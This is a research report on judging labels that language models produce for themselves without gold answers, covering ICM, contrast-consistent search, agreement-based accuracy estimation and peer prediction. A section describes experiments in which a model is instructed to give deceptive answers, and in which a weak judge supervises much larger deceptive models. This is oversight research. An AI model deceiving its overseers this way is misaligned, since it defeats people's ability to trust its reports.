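# Judging labels a language model produces for itself when no correct answer is available

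## How a model labels its own data, and the ways a correct answer can be missing

Unsupervised elicitation means getting a pretrained language model to label data for a task without giving it any outside labels. A researcher supplies only the items, such as solutions to maths problems or pairs of chatbot replies, and a sentence describing the task. This approach is attractive because human labels cost money and are sometimes wrong, and on some tasks people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the main method discussed below. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other.

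Researchers normally judge such a method by its accuracy, the share of its labels that match known answers. But many of the tasks for which people want a method without human labels have no known answers, so researchers can't measure accuracy and need another way to judge the method.

### Models, labels and rewards

A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. Researchers can still get labels from it by ending a prompt with a phrase such as "I think this Claim is" and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. This is zero-shot labelling if the prompt contains no labelled examples. Few-shot prompting puts labelled examples before the question, and the model's predictions shift to continue whatever pattern the examples follow. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters on the examples.

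A gold label is any label that researchers treat as the correct answer when they score a method, regardless of where it came from.

Labels such as "reply A is better than reply B" matter because chat assistants learn from them. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a framework for simulating this kind of training, describes the usual sequence. People compare pairs of replies. A reward model, itself a language model with further training, learns from those comparisons to give any reply a numerical score, with the preferred reply in each pair scoring higher. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant towards replies that score well. Mistakes in the labels can therefore pass into the reward model and from there into the assistant.

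### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM needs a way to compare one complete labelling of a dataset with another, without looking at any answers. Its score has two parts.

Mutual predictability is the main one. Take a labelled dataset D. Hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. Repeat this for every example, take logarithms and add them up:

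P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here xᵢ is an item and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower, so the highest possible total is zero. A thousand labels that each have probability 0.9 give a total of about −105, and a thousand at 0.6 give about −511. A high total means that the labels follow a pattern that the model can learn from the rest of the set. Any such pattern can produce a high total, including giving every item the same label.

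Logical consistency, the other part, is there to exclude that solution. The researcher states a simple rule about which labels clash: "A beats B" and "B beats A" cannot both be true, and two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be correct. I(D) counts the clashing pairs. The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability weighs against contradiction. Wen and colleagues started at α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30.

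Four statements about harmlessness illustrate the score. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second says the reverse. The third says that hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. There are sixteen ways to label the four statements true or false, but a statement and its reverse must get opposite labels, which leaves four. Of these, False, True, False, True scores highest, because the model's understanding of "harmless" groups honesty with correct code and makes it more likely that both are the harmless option than that neither is.

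The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the probabilities below are invented. Here α is 50, and for simplicity each label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
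| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The top two rows of the table both obey the rule perfectly, and each follows one clear principle, but the second row reverses the principle of the first. Only what the model has learned about the word "harmless" separates them. A model that had learned a mistaken idea of harmlessness would favour the mistaken row by the same arithmetic.

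The other is that the worst labelling scores highest. Calling everything true breaks the rule for both pairs, and the penalty is 4 because the formula as written counts each clash twice. That is small compared with fifty times the gain in predictability. Wen and colleagues had this problem in practice. Maximising U(D) alone still left substantial contradictions, so they added a separate repair step to the search.

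### How the search runs

A dataset of a thousand items with two possible labels each has 2^1,000 possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM looks for a good one with a method modelled on simulated annealing, a standard search technique that sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The search begins by choosing a small number of examples, typically eight, and labelling them at random. The number is a compromise. With none, the model has no context from which to pick up the task and performs close to chance. With random labels on the entire dataset, the search often gets stuck in a bad arrangement. The algorithm then goes through the same steps again and again:

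1. It draws an example, which may be new or may already have a label. New examples that stand in a logical relation to labelled ones get a much higher chance of selection, by a factor of 100 for instance.
2. It gives the example whichever label the model finds more probable in light of the current labelled set.
3. It repairs contradictions. For a clashing pair, it lists every consistent way to label the two items and takes the one with the highest score, provided that this improves U(D).
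4. It compares the new score with the old one. If the score has risen, the change stands. If the score has fallen by some amount d, the change stands with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

Suppose that, in the last step, the new label has probability 0.9 and leaves everything else unchanged. With α at 50, adding it lowers U(D) by about 5.3, because every added logarithm is negative. The algorithm keeps such a label about 59% of the time at the first iteration, and less than 2% of the time by the thousandth. A label that also makes the other labels more predictable has a better chance. This is consistent with the paper's remark that a large α tends to give better labels but can make the algorithm reject new ones too often. Wen and colleagues adjusted α by watching the speed of the search, without consulting any answers.

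A correct new label may contradict several wrong ones already in the set. Because the repair comes before the comparison, the old labels can change before the new one is judged. In a sample of 128 items, the search needed an average of two to four iterations per item. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started it with wrong labels, final accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

The consistency rule matters more on some benchmarks than on others. Without it, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example in one benchmark of paired replies, but this rarely happened on a benchmark about common misconceptions.

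A person still contributes at every stage by supplying the rule and the task description. Wen, Ankner and colleagues say in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, that the algorithm does not remove the need for a human-written task description or set of principles, because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### Accuracy as the ordinary measure

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three benchmarks, using the Llama 3.1 base models. In GSM8K, the task is to mark proposed solutions to school maths problems as right or wrong. In TruthfulQA, it is to mark proposed answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. In Alpaca, it is to say which of two replies to a user's request is more helpful and harmless. ICM labelled between 2,000 and 2,600 training items for each benchmark. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on those labels and measured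 how often its predictions on separate test items matched the gold labels.

With ICM, the model reached 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 78.1% when fine-tuned on gold labels. On TruthfulQA it reached 90.9% with ICM and 92.0% with gold labels. On Alpaca it reached 68.0% with ICM and 65.5% with ordinary human labels, which record one person's judgement per item. Zero-shot labelling by the base models scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, where chance is also about 50%.

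These results are good by the usual standard, but that standard differs between benchmarks. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the final number, and had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare the intermediate steps with the benchmark's own solutions. The gold labels therefore depend partly on a model's judgment. Alpaca has no answer key for which reply is more helpful, so its gold label is the majority vote of four people, and the 68.0% accuracy measures agreement with that vote.

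In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois and colleagues collected human comparisons of replies to Alpaca instructions and found that one person matched the majority of three others 66% of the time. Wen and colleagues do not say that their labels come from that collection, so the 66% and the 68.0% may not be comparable. Still, if one person disagrees with the majority a third of the time, it is hard to call a disagreement a mistake. The written guidelines in *AlpacaFarm* rather encourage such disagreement. Dubois and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether a reply is accurate and also which one they prefer on aesthetic grounds, such as when choosing between two poems, and finally told them to go by their own judgement and preference.

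A majority vote can be a defensible standard when the voters are all judging the same thing. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in German TikTok comments, an independent expert relabeled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of the items where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another. This is evidence that the workers were judging, with some error, something the expert could see too. Still, agreement between pairs of workers dropped to between 56% and 69% on the contested topics. When people each report their own taste, they aren't judging a shared object, so adding voters only gives a better estimate of what most people like.

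Researchers can also use gold labels to detect failures. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tried to reproduce ICM on the same datasets with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to use gold labels to stop the search at its peak, since a user without them would not know when to stop.

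They also found that information about the gold labels had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency rule required two responses to the same question to share a label exactly when their gold labels matched. One question asks for the largest European city that does not host a national government, and four of the proposed answers (London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg) have the same gold label. The rule therefore restricted the search to labeling all four true or all four false. If one is obviously wrong to the model, the other three must be labeled false too. The 90.9% therefore overstates what the model could do on its own, though by how much is unclear.

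Shrivastava and colleagues raise a broader doubt about how hard these benchmarks are. They closed between 83% and 100% of the gap between zero-shot labelling and prompting with gold labels by using a simple procedure that feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples and enforces consistency. The procedure does not directly optimise mutual predictability, although reusing predictions may raise it. When they enlarged the training sets from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while the unsupervised methods gained less, and mostly nothing. They did not run ICM at that size. Near-equality with gold labels may therefore be a feature of small training sets on fairly easy tasks. Researchers could make each of these criticisms only because they had gold labels.

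### Three ways for the answer to be missing

It helps to ask why a task has no gold labels, because the reason determines what could replace them.

Sometimes several answers are valid, which *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls subjectivity and distinguishes from error, where an annotator has misread the guidelines or stopped paying attention. Because of this distinction, many researchers now prefer "human label variation" to "disagreement", which suggests that somebody must be wrong. Collecting more data does not remove this variation. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection across Arabic dialects, cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which disagreement persisted as they gathered more ratings. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that models trained and scored on aggregated labels may reproduce only the majority's perspective.

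One way to keep more of the variation is to score a method against a label distribution, the share of people who choose each answer to an item. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) calls this a "soft" label, as opposed to a "hard" label, which names a single class. Another way is to label on behalf of a persona, a described group or type of person, such as the people of a country or the supporters of a party. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) run ICM this way in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. Their gold label for a survey question is the majority answer within the group, so the substitution seen on Alpaca happens again within each group.

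In other tasks, the correct answer depends on one person. A ranking of poems for a particular reader is correct if it matches that reader's preferences, even if everyone else disagrees. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) formalizes this. The ordinary model of annotation assumes that each item j has one true value μⱼ, from which annotators' labels can differ. The extended model gives each annotator i their own true value μᵢⱼ for the item, an "individual ground truth", and accounts separately for how reliably the annotator expresses it. Two people can then give opposite labels without either making a mistake, and a person can also give a label that doesn't match their own view.

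The natural way to score labels for a private preference is to compare them with held-out ratings, which are judgements that a real person gave, that the labelling method never saw, and that are used only for scoring. The score should be reported with retest agreement, which is how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. If a reader departs at random from her settled preference one time in ten, two of her answers to the same question will agree 82% of the time, and a method that captured her settled preference perfectly would still match only 90% of her ratings.

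Researchers can avoid using real people by planting a preference, a labelling rule they choose themselves so that they know the right answer. Wen and colleagues planted a preference for poems that mention the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. They attribute this to salience, which is how readily a model picks out a concept as the one that organises a set of examples. The instruction to choose the better poem gives no hint that the sun matters.

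Some questions have a well-defined correct answer that people cannot find in practice. A long piece of code, for example, either contains a hidden flaw or does not, whether or not any reviewer can find it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) simulate this situation by withholding known answers from the unsupervised methods and using them at the end for scoring. They acknowledge that such answers would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability. Experiments of this type, including one in which ICM predicts the gender of a blog's author better than human annotators do, rely on the assumption that methods that succeed where people can check the answers will also succeed where nobody can.

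Real datasets mix these situations. A single Alpaca item can involve both a checkable fact and a matter of style. Canavan and colleagues deliberately mixed solutions to maths problems with normative political claims in one dataset. They argue that a good method should give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect solutions very low scores, and political claims something in between. On these benchmarks, ICM as published assigns either True or False to every item it labels, whether or not the item has a true answer.

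### One pair of poems

The choice of target can change whether a label is correct, even when all the facts are known. Suppose ten people read two poems. Six prefer poem A and four, including a reader called Ann, prefer poem B. If a method returns the label "A is better", the label is correct when the target is the majority's preference but wrong when the target is Ann's.

The label is wrong if the target is Ann's preference and right if the target is the preference of most readers. If the target is the share of readers who prefer each poem, the correct answer is 60% for A and 40% for B, and a bare "A" is some distance from it rather than simply right or wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* describes shared tasks on learning from disagreement that measure this distance by adding up the gaps between predicted and observed shares. Read as 100% for A, the label has two gaps of 0.4, which total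 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 2. A method that answered "60% A" would have a distance of zero but would not help choose a poem for Ann.

If four more people read the poems and all prefer B, the share for A falls from 60% to about 43%. The label "A" is then wrong by the majority standard, although none of the original ten has changed their mind. Ann's answer also stays the same. An accuracy figure on a task like this is hard to interpret without knowing whose answers went into it and how the researchers combined them.

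### Labels that fit together and labels that are right

Coherence here means how well a set of labels scores on mutual predictability. It depends on the labels and the model, but not on whether the labels are true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a score closely related to the ICM score, in which the model predicts each label from the ones before it. The paper's explanation of why coherent labels are often accurate assumes that the model's prior expectations are already a good approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. Nobody can confirm this assumption by examining the labels, because it concerns how the model relates to the world.

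Good evidence that coherence is useful comes from the accuracy-matched control, a set of labels that researchers alter at random until it is as accurate as the elicited set but less coherent. Wen and colleagues found that models given ICM's labels did substantially better than models given equally accurate labels with random errors, and Mahbub and colleagues later found the same with personas. But researchers need gold labels to match the two sets for accuracy, so they can't use this control when no correct answer is available. The control also tests whether coherent labels teach a model more than equally accurate but less coherent ones, not whether coherent labels are correct. Labels that are coherent but mistaken might teach a model their mistake just as efficiently.

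In the harmlessness example, a labelling and the same labelling with every label flipped both obeyed the rule, but anyone who reads English can tell at once which is wrong. A quick reading can't settle this for a stranger's taste in poems or a proof that no mathematician can follow. The question for the rest of this report is therefore what other observation would distinguish correct labels from labels that are consistent with each other but wrong.

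## What consistency and agreement can establish without human labels

Disagreement between readers limits how accurate a label-free method can be on matters of taste. Suppose Ann and another reader, Ben, each choose the better poem in the same 1,000 pairs, and their choices differ in 400. A method that sees only the poems and an instruction to pick the better one returns the same labels whichever reader the user has in mind. Its label matches exactly one reader in each of the 400 disputed pairs, and both or neither in each of the other 600. It can therefore get at most 400 + 600 + 600 = 1,600 matches out of 2,000, an average accuracy of 80%.

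In general, if two people disagree on a fraction d of yes/no items, then

average accuracy over the two ≤ 1 − d/2

If Ann and Ben disagree on 40% of items (d = 0.4), the method might score 80% for each reader, or 100% for Ann and 60% for Ben, but its average score can't exceed 80%. A larger model or a longer search can't raise that ceiling. With more than two people, the best single label for an item is the majority's, so the ceiling is the average share of people in the majority. For the ten readers who split six to four over a pair of poems, the ceiling is 60%.

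A method can exceed this limit only if it receives an input that differs between Ann and Ben. If the model could already predict how both of them choose, Ann's answer on one pair they disagree about would be enough to tell her from Ben. But the model has no prior information about most users, who could have any of a great many tastes. There are at most 2^k possible sets of k yes/no answers, so a method that receives them can produce at most 2^k different labellings of the same items. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, and only if the model can already predict how each kind chooses.

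A description of the person also helps if it is relevant to the disputed items. But everyone who fits the description gets the same labels, so disagreement within each group still limits accuracy. If two supporters of one party disagree on 20% of survey questions, a method that uses only their party cannot average more than 90% accuracy across the two.

On factual tasks, an instruction to label claims as true or false serves as the description. It is meant to distinguish truth from other things the labels could follow, such as what most people believe. Some researchers hoped that true answers would also have a recognisable structure.

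### Why consistency does not single out the truth

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. For each yes/no question, the researcher writes two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as its input, gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ and p⁻. CCS trains the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

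(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term discourages the probe from assigning every statement a probability of 0.5. The calculation uses no labels. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share.

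Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible value of this loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether a question mentions an animal, giving p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that does and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so the loss is zero. This probe answers yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are whales fish?", even though the second answer is wrong.

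A second theorem covers probes with less extreme probabilities. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, both probabilities are subtracted from 1. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, they become 0.1 and 0.8. The answer flips from yes to no, while the left-hand term stays at 0.01. The right-hand term as Burns and colleagues wrote it would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and used a symmetric version, which stays at 0.01. With that version, any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss.

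These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that the simple linear probes used in CCS could express them. In practice, the result depends on the prompt, the training procedure and the model. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS succeeds mostly because truth is prominent in the activations, and only a little because of the consistency requirement.

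CCS also assigns the same loss to a probe and to its opposite, which swaps every yes and no. Choosing between them takes only one bit of information, but that bit has to come from labels. Burns and colleagues chose whichever was more than 50% accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem even with stricter consistency requirements. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs are often consistent too. Burns suggested in 2022 that there might be few enough truth-like features for researchers to list them and identify the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many.

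### Whether mutual predictability answers the objection

Wen and colleagues accept this criticism of CCS and reply that ICM meets it by adding mutual predictability. This partly answers the criticism. CCS scores each question separately, so the answer to one doesn't restrict the answer to another. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. If someone labels 1,000 items by tossing a coin, the model gives each label a probability of only about 0.5, and the log probabilities add up to about −693. If each label had a probability of 0.9, they would add up to about −105. An arbitrary property therefore can't get a perfect score unless the model can learn it from examples.

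A counting argument shows roughly how much this narrows the choice. The argument is simplest for the related score from *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, in which the model predicts each label from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to those labels gives the probability of the complete labelling, and the probabilities of all possible labellings add up to 1. So at most 2^b labellings can each have a probability of 2^−b or higher. If a thousand labels each get a probability of 0.9, their joint probability is about 2^−152, so up to 2^152 labellings could score at least that well. That is a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000 possible labellings, but still an enormous number.

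Highly predictable labellings may include the true one, the one most people would give, and the one a particular party's supporters would give. If two rules are equally easy for the model to learn, they get the same score. Even labelling each item according to a meaningless word at its end, like those Farquhar and colleagues inserted in some experiments, would be highly predictable.

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with CCS. CCS reached 67.0% on GSM8K, 63.0% on TruthfulQA and 53.0% on Alpaca, about 10, 28 and 15 points below ICM. They favored CCS by using its best layer and the better of its two directions, which can only be chosen with gold labels. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of mutual predictability, because CCS trains a small probe on a fixed model while the ICM figures come from fine-tuned models, and the leak described earlier raises ICM's TruthfulQA figure.

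Shrivastava and colleagues came closer to isolating mutual predictability by building a probe inspired by it. The probe did about as well as CCS on a few datasets, and both often came close to a probe trained with labels. In hindsight this did not surprise them, because for a probe, mutual predictability is another way of pushing examples away from the boundary between the two classes, which the right-hand term of the CCS loss also does. They add that the datasets were not designed to make such methods fail.

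So mutual predictability eliminates most arbitrary labellings, but neither comparison shows that it selects the truth over a false rule that the model can learn just as easily.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

The methods described so far examine the labels of a single model. If several labellers answer the same questions, their rates of agreement can show how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows the answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a well-known method of this kind in 1979.

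Suppose three labellers have accuracies a, b and c, and each is as accurate on items whose answer is yes as on items whose answer is no. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that learning that one labeller got an item wrong gives no clue about the others. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the three pairs agree at rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62.

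To work backwards from these rates, put each accuracy on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, by writing u = 2a − 1, v = 2b − 1 and w = 2c − 1. Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting 1 then gives the product of two of these numbers:

uv = 0.48, uw = 0.32, vw = 0.24

Then u² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so u is 0.8 and a is 0.9. The same steps give 0.8 and 0.7 for the others.

The square root could also be −0.8, and three labellers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree at the same rates, so one has to assume that the labellers are generally better than chance. Two labellers are too few because their agreement rate gives only one equation for two unknown accuracies.

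Small samples can also produce impossible estimates. With 100 items, the last agreement rate has a standard error of about 0.05. If it came out at 0.57 instead of 0.62, the equations would give the best labeller an accuracy above 100%.

*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a more general procedure, expectation maximisation. The procedure starts with a guess at the true labels, uses it to estimate how often each labeller mistakes one class for another, then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariances between labellers, which have the same product structure as the equations above. It proves that the resulting estimates approach the correct values as the data grow, if the labellers' errors are independent.

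In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logical constraints as well as agreement to estimate the accuracy of classifiers. For example, if two categories exclude each other and the classifiers assign an item to both, at least one classifier must be wrong. On four real datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. This is good evidence that agreement can help estimate accuracy without labels, at least for tasks with definite categories.

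*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) gives examples of labellers whose errors might be nearly independent, such as advisers who did not communicate or algorithms based on different design principles. But agreement rates can look normal even when independence fails completely. Suppose the three labellers are judging which of two replies is more helpful, but all of them respond to length instead. They identify the longer reply with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors about length are independent. Pairs of labellers then agree at rates of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, as before.

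The table assumes that a labeller's mistakes about length are unrelated to whether the longer reply is the more helpful one.

| What the three labellers follow | Agreement rates | Accuracies the equations give | Actual accuracies for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 |
| Length, where the longer reply is more helpful in 70% of pairs | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 |
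| Length, where length is unrelated to helpfulness | 0.74, 0.66, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

The equations give the right accuracies for length in the bottom two rows, but the agreement rates do not show that length was the wrong thing to measure. A majority vote of the three would pick the longer reply about 90% of the time, and in the bottom row it would pick the more helpful reply half the time.

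The general formula for agreement has an extra term for how much more often two labellers err together than chance would predict. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) stresses that the error rates do not determine this term. Three labellers therefore give three equations with six unknowns, which are the three error rates and one such term for each pair. The paper accepts the general equations but calls their usual application to independent classifiers flawed and logically inconsistent.

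Repeated runs of ICM on one model are a particularly poor substitute for independent labellers. All the runs use the same model to assess which labels belong together, so an error in that assessment can affect every run. Agreement between runs measures how stable the search is.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using different models might make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This rate was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models, and for pairs from the same developer or with the same base architecture. If the pattern holds for newer models, agreement will become weaker evidence that a label is correct as models improve.

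Part of that correlation may come from the questions. The paper acknowledges that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may prefer those answers without sharing any particular flaw. The measure is also useless for yes/no labels, because two wrong answers are always the same. The relevant test for those labels is whether two models are wrong on the same questions more often than their separate error rates would predict.

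*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for randomness in individual answers by having each model answer every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Among the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, the paper measures the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. This share ranged from 0.021 to 0.465 for four pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions.

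The upper figure is high. If models that erred picked one of the three wrong options at random, the measure could not exceed one third, however often they were wrong. These four pairs are illustrations and do not give a typical rate, but they show that the rate can vary widely with the choice of models.

Both papers need reference answers to measure these correlations. Anyone applying the three-labeller equations to a task without answers has to assume that models with fairly independent errors on science questions will also err independently on the new task. This assumption is especially doubtful for questions of taste, where the models may all have learned the same popular preference.

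### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

Economists have studied how to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. One approach, peer prediction, pays each person according to how much their answer helps predict what others say. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) applies peer prediction to language models.

Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert although it may be much weaker, estimates the probability of participant t's answer before and after it sees participant s's answer. Participant s then earns

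log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ)

where Aₛ and Aₜ are the two answers. If seeing Aₛ raises the expert's probability for Aₜ from 0.25 to 0.5, participant s earns 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.2, participant s loses 0.22. The procedure repeats this with every pair of participants and every expert.

Subtracting the earlier probability removes the advantage that identical labels have under mutual predictability. An answer scores zero if seeing it leaves the expert's probability for the other answer unchanged at 0.95.

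The basic theorem assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior, or view of how likely each combination of answers is. Then honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning no participant can expect to gain by changing strategy alone. No other equilibrium gives a higher average reward, though another might give an equal one. For example, if every participant swapped yes and no and the experts expected this, the answers would be just as useful for predicting one another.

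"Honest" here means that a participant reports the answer it arrived at. Models that share a misconception and report it faithfully are therefore honest, and their answers predict one another well. Honesty is at least well defined for questions of taste, but a reader with unusual preferences gains little from it. If Ann's choices are unrelated to anyone else's, her honest answers earn zero on average, the same as random ones.

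Qiu, Carroll and Allen call the assumption of a shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. They show that honest answering is approximately an equilibrium when the groups of participants and experts are large and their priors are drawn independently from one population, with limits on how much those priors can vary.

Their formula for a sufficient group size can give large numbers. For example, it gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts when both of its measures of variation are 1, there are four possible answers, the tolerated gain from dishonesty is 0.1 and the chance of failure is 5%. The theorem does not cover smaller groups, though they may also work because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

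The main training experiment used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and a 135-million-parameter model as the only expert. It used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. Qiu, Carroll and Allen first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each pair as the better one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

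In separate tests, direct judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size.

The training experiment is stronger evidence than a theorem alone, because the researchers checked accuracy against answers that the scoring never used. But three of the four participants had no instructions to deceive, so correct answers had a good chance of fitting with the others. The theorems cover a single deceptive participant among honest ones, not participants who collude. Models with the same training could all make the same mistake, which would look much like collusion even if none of them intended it.

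### Coherence as a preference for simple labellings

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, another 2026 paper with Tianyi Qiu as first author, offers an explanation of why searching for coherent labels often improves accuracy. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated solutions so that a model does not just memorise its training examples. Highly coherent labels have a short description, because someone with the pretrained model needs few extra bits to write them down. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, a thousand labels take about 152 bits, compared with 1,000 bits at a probability of 0.5.

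The paper proves a bound that connects description length with accuracy. Suppose someone checks N items drawn at random from the dataset. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on the checked items differs from the accuracy on the whole dataset by at most

√((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where L is the description length in bits. For 152 bits, 1,000 checked items and δ = 0.05, the limit is 39 percentage points. If each label had a probability of 0.99, L would be about 14.5 bits and the limit would fall to 13 points.

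With no checked items, N is zero and the bound gives no information. If the checked items were not used to choose the labels, ordinary sampling statistics would give a margin of about 4 points for 1,000 items, regardless of coherence. The bound is useful when someone has fitted the labelling to known answers, because it holds for all labellings at once.

Another theorem shows that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from defining a short description with the model whose predictions are closest to the process that generated the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. They acknowledge that the guarantee is a lower bound in the worst case, that it requires a strong assumption about very unlikely outcomes, and that they did not run an experiment comparing coherence with other forms of regularisation.

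The theorem also assumes some labelled examples, while ICM has none. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model already encodes examples from its earlier training, so that maximising coherence alone has much the same effect as fitting those examples with a penalty for complexity. They support this with a heuristic argument.

One objection is that the method might find any coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. The paper again answers that the pretrained model's knowledge makes most false alternatives less coherent. It leaves open whether this is enough to single out one correct answer.

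This explanation is more plausible for school mathematics than for the taste of a stranger like Ann, because pretraining data contains a lot of correct arithmetic but probably nothing about her. Qiu and colleagues note that the loss of accuracy can be arbitrarily large when the new questions are unrelated to the earlier training examples.

One of the paper's examples shows how coherence treats preferences. People choose one sauce for burgers and one for fries. Mayonnaise for both is the choice of 30%, and the other 70% divide equally among four other combinations, at 17.5% each. The most coherent answer is mayonnaise for both, even though more people (35%) choose mustard for burgers. In this example, coherence therefore selects the most common combination, which is wrong on both questions for 70% of people.

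### Knowing when to stop the search

These theories describe what a successful search would find, but the search can also fail, and the user then needs some sign that it has. In the clearest example, accuracy on Alpaca fell from about 75% to about 46%, using settings that Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed with ICM's developers. With 256 labels, 46% is within ordinary sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing, so the search had probably lost the concept without reversing it. On the task of predicting a blog author's gender, accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

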